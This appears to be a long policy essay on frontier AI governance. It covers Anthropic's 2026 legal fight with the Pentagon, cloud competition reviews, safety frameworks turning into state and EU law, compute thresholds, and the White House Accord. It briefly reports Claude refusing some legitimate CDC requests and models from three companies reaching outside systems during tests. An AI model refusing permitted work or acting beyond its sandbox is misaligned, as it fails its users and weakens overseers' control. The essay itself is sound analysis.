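Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for them to allow work such as offensive cyber operations, but it kept these two bans.

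Those bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. The Department or its contractors ran the models, and Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

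The Pentagon's spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Department and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about those practices than about who should decide the unclear cases. If a new kind of data analysis were lawful but Anthropic considered it mass surveillance, the Department would want the matter settled by law, and Anthropic by its contract.

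Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. In early March he formally named it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
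|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | A designation under a military procurement law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | A designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
| First ruling | March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: against the government | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The military procurement law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Her ruling still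 left the government free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit majority saw the restrictions themselves as a possible danger. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court rejected the claim of retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers.

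This concern has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The Department can test for unwanted refusals before it deploys a model, but tests could miss rare ones. However, this is a problem with model behavior that any developer's model could have. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, and relied instead on its loss of trust in Anthropic.

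Joel Thayer, writing for a think tank allied with the administration, makes a broader argument for the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer replied at the appeals hearing in May that a customer who dislikes the terms can choose not to buy the product (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Both positions allow the Department to decline to buy from Anthropic, but they differ on whether it may also keep Anthropic out of its contractors' work.

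Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue of $30 billion that spring. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because military contractors are also its customers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing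 because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. While both decisions remain in effect, a contractor may use Claude in its civilian business but not on defence contracts.

Anthropic still has its two bans, and the Department never carried out its threat to compel service. But the Department has so far avoided these limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break, and Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use". A developer's limit restrains a government only if the government can't get a similar model elsewhere, or if the other developers insist on the same limit.

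Anthropic's power came from its contract and its legal rights over the model, and the Department's came from procurement law and the size of its contractors' business. Compute played little direct part on either side, but it mattered indirectly because several companies had enough chips to build a substitute for the model.

### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have examined the contracts between cloud providers and AI developers mainly for their effects on prices and market entry. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on documents the agency had compelled the companies to provide. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment.

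The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive dealings. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers, restrict other companies' access to compute and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened some of these terms, but no authority ordered them to.

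Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether four partnerships counted as mergers and investigated none of them in depth. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control. The test in merger law is whether one company has acquired enough influence over another. A landlord can have a great deal of power over a tenant without owning shares in it, so this test would miss SpaceX's position.

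The CMA's separate inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Even at 30% each, the two companies alone would bring the Herfindahl index to 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on them directly.

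In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the Digital Markets Act's rules for "gatekeepers", although neither meets the usual size thresholds. In a third investigation, the Commission is assessing whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing, since the drafters had mostly consumer platforms in mind.

### Separation, interoperability and equal treatment

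Structural separation would stop a company from owning both a cloud and a frontier developer, or from investing in one while running the other. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for measures of this kind in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drawing on older American laws for railways, banks and utilities. Separation would remove a cloud provider's reason to favour its own models. Google, for instance, would no longer have to choose between supplying its own DeepMind and supplying Anthropic when chips are scarce.

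But even after separation, an independent cloud company could still refuse a customer, and there would be no more clouds than before. Separation would also have blocked much of the money that helped Anthropic become a competitor. A narrower rule could let cloud companies invest while barring them from demanding exclusivity or using a tenant's confidential information in their own products. That would address most of the FTC staff's concerns.

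Interoperability rules are meant to make switching clouds easier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move, and from January 2027 it will abolish switching charges. The Act helps a company with years of stored records more than it helps a frontier developer. At five cents a gigabyte, a common list price for large transfers, moving 100 petabytes out of a cloud costs $5 million. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and cost about $100 to move.

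A frontier developer can't easily switch compute providers because it would have to find a hundred thousand available chips and rewrite its software to suit them. Code tuned for Google's TPUs does not run efficiently on Nvidia's chips without a lot of work. Common software standards could reduce that work, but they can't make more chips available.

A duty of equal treatment would deal most directly with refusals of service. A cloud company or a large developer would have to serve similar customers on similar terms and justify any exception. Anthropic would then have had to explain why Windsurf deserved less access than other coding tools, and Windsurf's possible sale to OpenAI might not have been enough reason.

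But safety rules also require companies to refuse some customers. A developer must be able to cut off a fraudster quickly, and staged release of a dangerous model treats customers unequally on purpose. If the law allows an exception for safety, companies will be tempted to describe commercial refusals as safety decisions, but without one, the law will weaken some of the few safeguards developers have.

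Procedural rules could ease this conflict. A provider could suspend an account immediately for suspected misuse, but it would have to give written reasons and face a quick outside review. It would have to give several months' notice before refusing service for commercial reasons. Windsurf would have had time to find another model, and SpaceX could not reclaim a data centre on safety grounds without saying what Anthropic's AI had done. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* also argues that competition policy is insufficient without enforceable rights to review. Such rights would help even if the number of clouds stays the same, which is likely while a new one costs tens of billions of dollars to build.

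## How company practice becomes law, standards and government agreements

A developer's terms of use bind only its customers, but legislators or standards committees can adopt one company's practice and make it binding on its competitors too. The clearest example is the published safety framework. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and California has required one from every large frontier developer since January 2026.

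### From one company's policy to a promise by sixteen

ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, advised Anthropic on its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it listed "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it recommended. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Cohere, Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "not develop or deploy" a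 model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The Seoul text kept the structure of Anthropic's policy and its promise to stop, but left out the specific danger levels, so each company could choose its own. It set no penalty for breaking the promise.

Compute explains little of this first step. Google had far more chips than Anthropic in 2023, and ARC Evals had almost none. Anthropic's advantage was having a text ready when officials needed one. Having a frontier model also helped, because officials wanted a policy that a real developer had agreed to follow, and a university could only have proposed one.

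### What Europe and California kept, changed and added

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Until formal standards exist, developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must satisfy the European Commission in some other way, as CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* explains.

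Independent experts wrote the code after comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups responsible for safety. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their report influenced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that its main idea, published frameworks, came from the major developers, who had already made them an "industry best practice". They added that not all of these developers reported enough.

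| Text | Who drafted it | What it asks for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Anthropic, advised by ARC Evals | Danger levels, matching safeguards, and a pause if safeguards are late | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Two governments and the companies | A published framework, thresholds for intolerable risk, and a promise to stop above them | None |
| EU code (2025) | Independent experts, after wide consultation | A framework covering four named risks, criteria for acceptable risk, and outside evaluators in most cases | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
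| California's SB 53 (2025) | State legislators, after an expert report | A published framework that the developer must follow and review every year | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both laws kept the practice of identifying dangerous abilities, testing for them and applying safeguards, and both still let the developer decide how much risk is too much. A developer that signs the EU code must justify its decision to the regulator and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. California asks developers to describe their thresholds but does not require them to stop at any particular level. Its law therefore omits the promise to stop that Anthropic made in 2023 and 16 companies repeated in Seoul.

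The laws also added duties that many companies had not accepted. California's law covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, and protects employees who report dangers. The EU code includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, soon after Google signed the code. The timing is consistent with regulators influencing companies as well as the reverse, though it does not prove that the code prompted the change.

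California's most important addition is requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company breaks the law if it promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, but not if it wrote only that it "may consider" such a test.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much the wording of a company's framework matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had a high degree of autonomy.

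Companies can also keep their most ambitious commitments out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Developers can change even a binding framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The fines differ greatly. A fine of $1 million is an amount that would have paid for about half an hour of OpenAI's cloud computing in 2025. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion a year.

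### New York, Illinois and a national rule

New York followed a similar course to California's within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it with amendments that replaced much of its text with California's. The amendments removed the ban but kept the requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

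An early version of California's SB 53 also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Illinois's SB 315 is now the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws that Congress can then adopt as a single federal standard, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The federal law OpenAI wants would replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong, and it supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models.

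Lehane's plan would make the early state laws unusually valuable to whoever influences them. A phrase that a company gets into California's law could enter New York's law by amendment and then reach Congress as established practice. This could also fail, since a later state may add something the first one rejected, as Illinois did with audits.

### Compute thresholds

Several legislatures use training compute to decide which models a law covers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

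The formula C ≈ 6ND shows where a model falls. For models of 70 billion and 400 billion parameters (weights), each trained on 15 trillion tokens,

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Below, at 63% | Below, at 6% |
| 400 billion parameters | Above, at 3.6 times | Below, at 36% |

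The larger model's developer would have to notify the European Commission, though it could argue that the model lacks the abilities the law is meant to address. This model alone would not trigger any duties in California. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The smaller model would cross the European threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

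At the chip price used earlier for Grok 4, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many start-ups could therefore afford a run that reaches the European threshold, but California's revenue test exempts them from the state's heaviest duties.

Near a threshold, the method of counting can decide whether a model crosses it. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model then trains it by reinforcement learning, at about 10N operations per token. The model would cross the European threshold after 5.3 trillion more tokens, or after 8.8 trillion if the developer counted only the 6N operations spent on learning. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to also count computation that generates training data, which favours the 10N count.

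DeepSeek's R1 shows what a threshold can miss. The company built R1 on a model with 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion are active for each token, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting active weights gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the European threshold. Reinforcement learning added comparatively little. Yet in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that thresholds written before such reasoning models would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

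Better algorithms add to the problem. Ball estimates that they improve efficiency by around 400% a year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, below both thresholds. Thresholds also ignore the compute a model uses after training. If the 70-billion-parameter model made a thousand attempts at a problem and wrote a million tokens each time, it would use about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. None of this would count toward the thresholds, although one of the attempts might succeed where a single try would fail.

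A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because it starts to cover smaller firms that may struggle to comply. Ball would therefore regulate the company instead of the model, with rules that cover its research practices and the models it uses internally. California's revenue test is a step in that direction, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter for models that deserve closer study. Thresholds suit this role because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. They work badly as the only test, because a model just below the threshold then gets no scrutiny.

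### Standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum

Standards turn broad legal duties into procedures that a company can follow and an auditor can check. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its own work. A company can be certified for doing this well without showing that any particular model is safe.

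In Europe, a joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and medical care. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Members spend years on drafts and meetings, usually at their employer's expense. Large companies can easily spare staff for this work, but a consumer group may have nobody to send. Companies would have this advantage even if computing were free, because it comes from money and expertise.

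Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, so a member needs the compute to train one or the money to rent it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on what a safety framework should contain and how to test for dangerous abilities, and its members have agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats.

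The Forum's guidance has a route into law. California requires large developers to describe how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's members can therefore help write a practice, adopt it, and cite it in the frameworks the law requires them to publish. The EU code limits this kind of influence. It defines best practice largely by what developers accept, but for much of the work, including evaluations, it calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

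Some of this cooperation is useful. If one developer discovers a new way around safeguards, its rivals need to know quickly. Ball points out that competition law makes companies wary of sharing such information directly, so they need an intermediary. A public body could do the same job and would have less reason to settle for a standard that every member already meets.

### The American agreements of 2026

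Unlike the states, the US federal government negotiated with companies in 2026 and passed no general law on frontier models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

| Date | Step | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Agreements on government testing | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with revised terms for Anthropic and OpenAI |
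| 2 June | Executive order on testing before release | None named |
| Early August | Testing framework | A dozen or so, at a closed meeting |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| 31 December | Deadline for safety teams, auditors and a timetable for controls | The same six |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards | The same six |

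The May agreements let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models before release, in classified settings and with safeguards reduced or removed. This is better access than most private evaluators have. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their first agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports.

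President Trump's order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. Developers would reportedly give the government and selected partners up to 30 days with a model before its public release. The test will decide which models the scheme covers. It measures hacking ability directly, which avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but because it is classified, a developer outside the scheme can't work out how capable a model must be to be covered.

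The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but the government had other ways to apply pressure. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

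*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework on time but did not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several other companies reviewed it with officials. 高 reports that only the companies at the meeting would get the details, and that officials told them open-weight models would be exempt for now. More than a month later, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

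The idea for the September Accord came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met Trump. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped shape it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks, though Semafor and Politico each confirmed the main points with several of them.

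The Accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of safeguards the Accord calls for at each company: controls on dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

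The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 scored zero on internal audit, so the second layer would be a real change for some developers.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the Accord as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If Congress takes up the Accord, it will start from a text that the head of a regulated company first drafted.

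### Who writes the standards and picks the auditors

On 3 December the six companies agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month and to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement most naturally means that each company picks its own auditor and that the companies, separately or together, write the standards. This is not explicit, but the statement names no public body that must approve the auditors or the standards.

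The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

The government's own advice may arrive too late to influence the first standards. In October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including how to control models and hold developers accountable. The task force had 120 days for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days run from its first meeting on 15 October, they end on 12 February, twelve days after the companies' standards are due.

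In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator with full access, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls and asking it a few narrow questions. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the gap is plain from the Accord's four layers.

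American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that put independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. The Accord has a committee of independent directors, but no equivalent of the inspection board or the ban on selling other services.

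### What the list of signatories shows

The six signatories were Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the companies behind the five American labs that use the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although together they own about 36% of the world's AI compute. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch where the signatories agreed to the text. Stan gives no reason for their decision not to sign.

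The close match with Epoch AI's ranking is weak evidence that compute secured any developer a place. The same five developers also have leading models and many users, and three of the signatories had recently reported that their models had reached outside systems during tests. A list based on any of these facts would look much the same. Epoch AI's ranking also leaves out the compute that Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models, so one of them might belong among the top five.

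The Accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, so how a company used compute was always likely to matter more to whether it signed than whether it owned the chips. Anthropic signed even though it rents nearly all of its compute, while Microsoft, which owns far more, did not.

Zuckerberg's influence over the wording depended on something other than compute. Meta used less compute than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the end of 2025, and if Mistral had received all of Meta's chips the day before the state dinner, its chief executive would not have been seated next to the Speaker of the House.

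### Have the companies captured their regulators?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors.

On 9 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the August testing framework (ARI, 2026). They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

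The exemption for open-weight models makes the harm to small labs harder to judge. A start-up that publishes its weights avoids a delay of up to 30 days. But it does not learn what the government considers dangerous, and if the rules later cover open-weight models, its larger rivals will have known them for months. A small developer of closed models has the clearest complaint, because it may have to meet a standard it has never seen.

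According to CircleID's summary, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that in Europe, large companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules because regulators depend on their expertise and infrastructure. A regulator that needs a company's cloud, models and staff to do its job may hesitate to confront that company.

The usual reply is that regulators cannot write sensible rules without people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers. But hiring them invites suspicion, and the US government has had trouble resolving this. Axios reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days.

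But a need for expertise does not justify secrecy or letting a company write the text. The EU also consulted developers at length, yet independent experts wrote its code and published three drafts, so critics could see what changed. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went further than the AI Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive drafted a much shorter American text with no penalties. The contrast suggests that who drafts a text affects how demanding it is, although the EU code was also backed by a law.

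Some laws require more than companies had chosen to do, which is the best evidence against complete capture. Fines, whistleblower protection and Illinois's audits did not come from Anthropic's 2023 policy. The companies also disagree with one another, which gives officials who hear from all of them more choice than a united industry would. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model, while 高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open-weight models.

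However, legislators in both California and New York dropped bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, while keeping duties to publish a framework. Lobbying was probably part of the reason, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. Newsom also objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky, a criticism that many independent experts shared. The laws now go beyond company practice on disclosure and, in Illinois, on audits, but companies still decide whether to release a model.

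### Licensed private regulators

Ball proposes a compromise between self-regulation and a government agency. The government would license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency.

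In 2019, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested a market of licensed private regulators. Google now reportedly favours something similar, an industry-backed body under federal supervision that would verify voluntary safety audits.

Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several competing bodies could try different approaches. Unlike the Accord, his plan lets a public authority decide who may do the checking. It also gives companies that would otherwise see only drawbacks a reason to join.

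How worthwhile depends on the courts. Let p be the yearly chance of a successful claim over misuse, L the damages and C the yearly cost of oversight. Joining pays if

pL > C.

If a company faces a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment, protection from that judgment is worth $20 million a year. If courts hold the developer responsible in only a tenth of such cases, the protection is worth $2 million a year, and the company would reject any serious audit programme that cost more. American courts have not yet settled how far a developer is responsible for its customers' misuse, so the incentive to accept audits might be strong or negligible.

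The protection could also leave victims without compensation. Someone harmed by a fraud or cyberattack that a model made possible could no longer sue a certified developer, and the criminal may be impossible to find or have no money.

If developers can choose between a licensed body that requires $15 million of testing and one that requires $5 million, they also have a strong financial incentive to choose the second. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The government could withdraw a lenient body's licence, but only if its own staff could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The government would therefore still need some experts who did not depend on the developers, though fewer than it would need without private regulators.

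## Barriers for smaller developers, and what open weights change

Audits, safety frameworks and incident reports cost money, and an expense that is minor for a large developer could keep a small one out of the market. For most companies that train their own models, though, chips cost much more than compliance.

### What a new developer pays for

A company that wants to build and sell its own model must cover five main costs before it knows how many customers it will get.

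| Cost | What the money buys | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Experiments, failed attempts and the final run | $14 million for a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP, $680 million for one the size of Grok 4's |
| Serving | Chips to run the model | Nearly $900,000 a year for one copy of a very large model |
| Security | Protection for the weights and customers' data | Few public figures |
| Testing | Evaluations before and after release | $320,000 to run HAL's agent tests eight times |
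| Compliance | Lawyers, published frameworks, incident reports, audits | Depends on which laws apply |

Let p be the chance that the model succeeds, and V the profit it would then earn before these costs. Entering the market makes sense only if

pV > T + S + P + E + L,

where T is the cost of training, S of serving capacity, P of protecting the weights and data, E of evaluations and L of legal compliance.

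Suppose these costs are $200 million, $100 million, $20 million, $5 million and $5 million, for a total of $330 million, and the model has a 25% chance of success. The company should go ahead only if success would bring in more than $1.32 billion. Abolishing the compliance costs would lower that figure to $1.30 billion, while halving the price of compute would lower it to $720 million.

Compliance takes up a larger share of spending for companies that don't train a model from scratch. If a start-up spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model, a $5 million compliance bill doubles the project's cost.

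### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can gain from something that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. The competitors charge more or sell less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price. The firm gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the firm to lose money first.

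Suppose a new safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales and 10% for one with $50 million. If the large company makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it recovers the $5 million once the law keeps $10 million of its sales, or 0.02% of the total, from going to competitors. It might therefore support the law even if the law did little for safety.

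A dominant firm can also raise rivals' costs by tying up something they need, which for AI developers could be chips. When the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, a newcomer with a $100 million compute bill would have had to pay another $30 million, six times the hypothetical compliance cost. Developers with long fixed-price leases avoided the increase, although there is no public evidence that they signed those leases to hurt smaller rivals.

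### Which developers the laws burden

American state laws spare the $50 million company most of these costs. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $5 million is less than 1% of revenue. A smaller developer that passes California's compute threshold still has to publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents. The laws therefore fall mainly on the companies that are said to benefit from them. They could still favour the largest companies over a mid-sized challenger, since $5 million is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $600 million and a smaller share for the largest.

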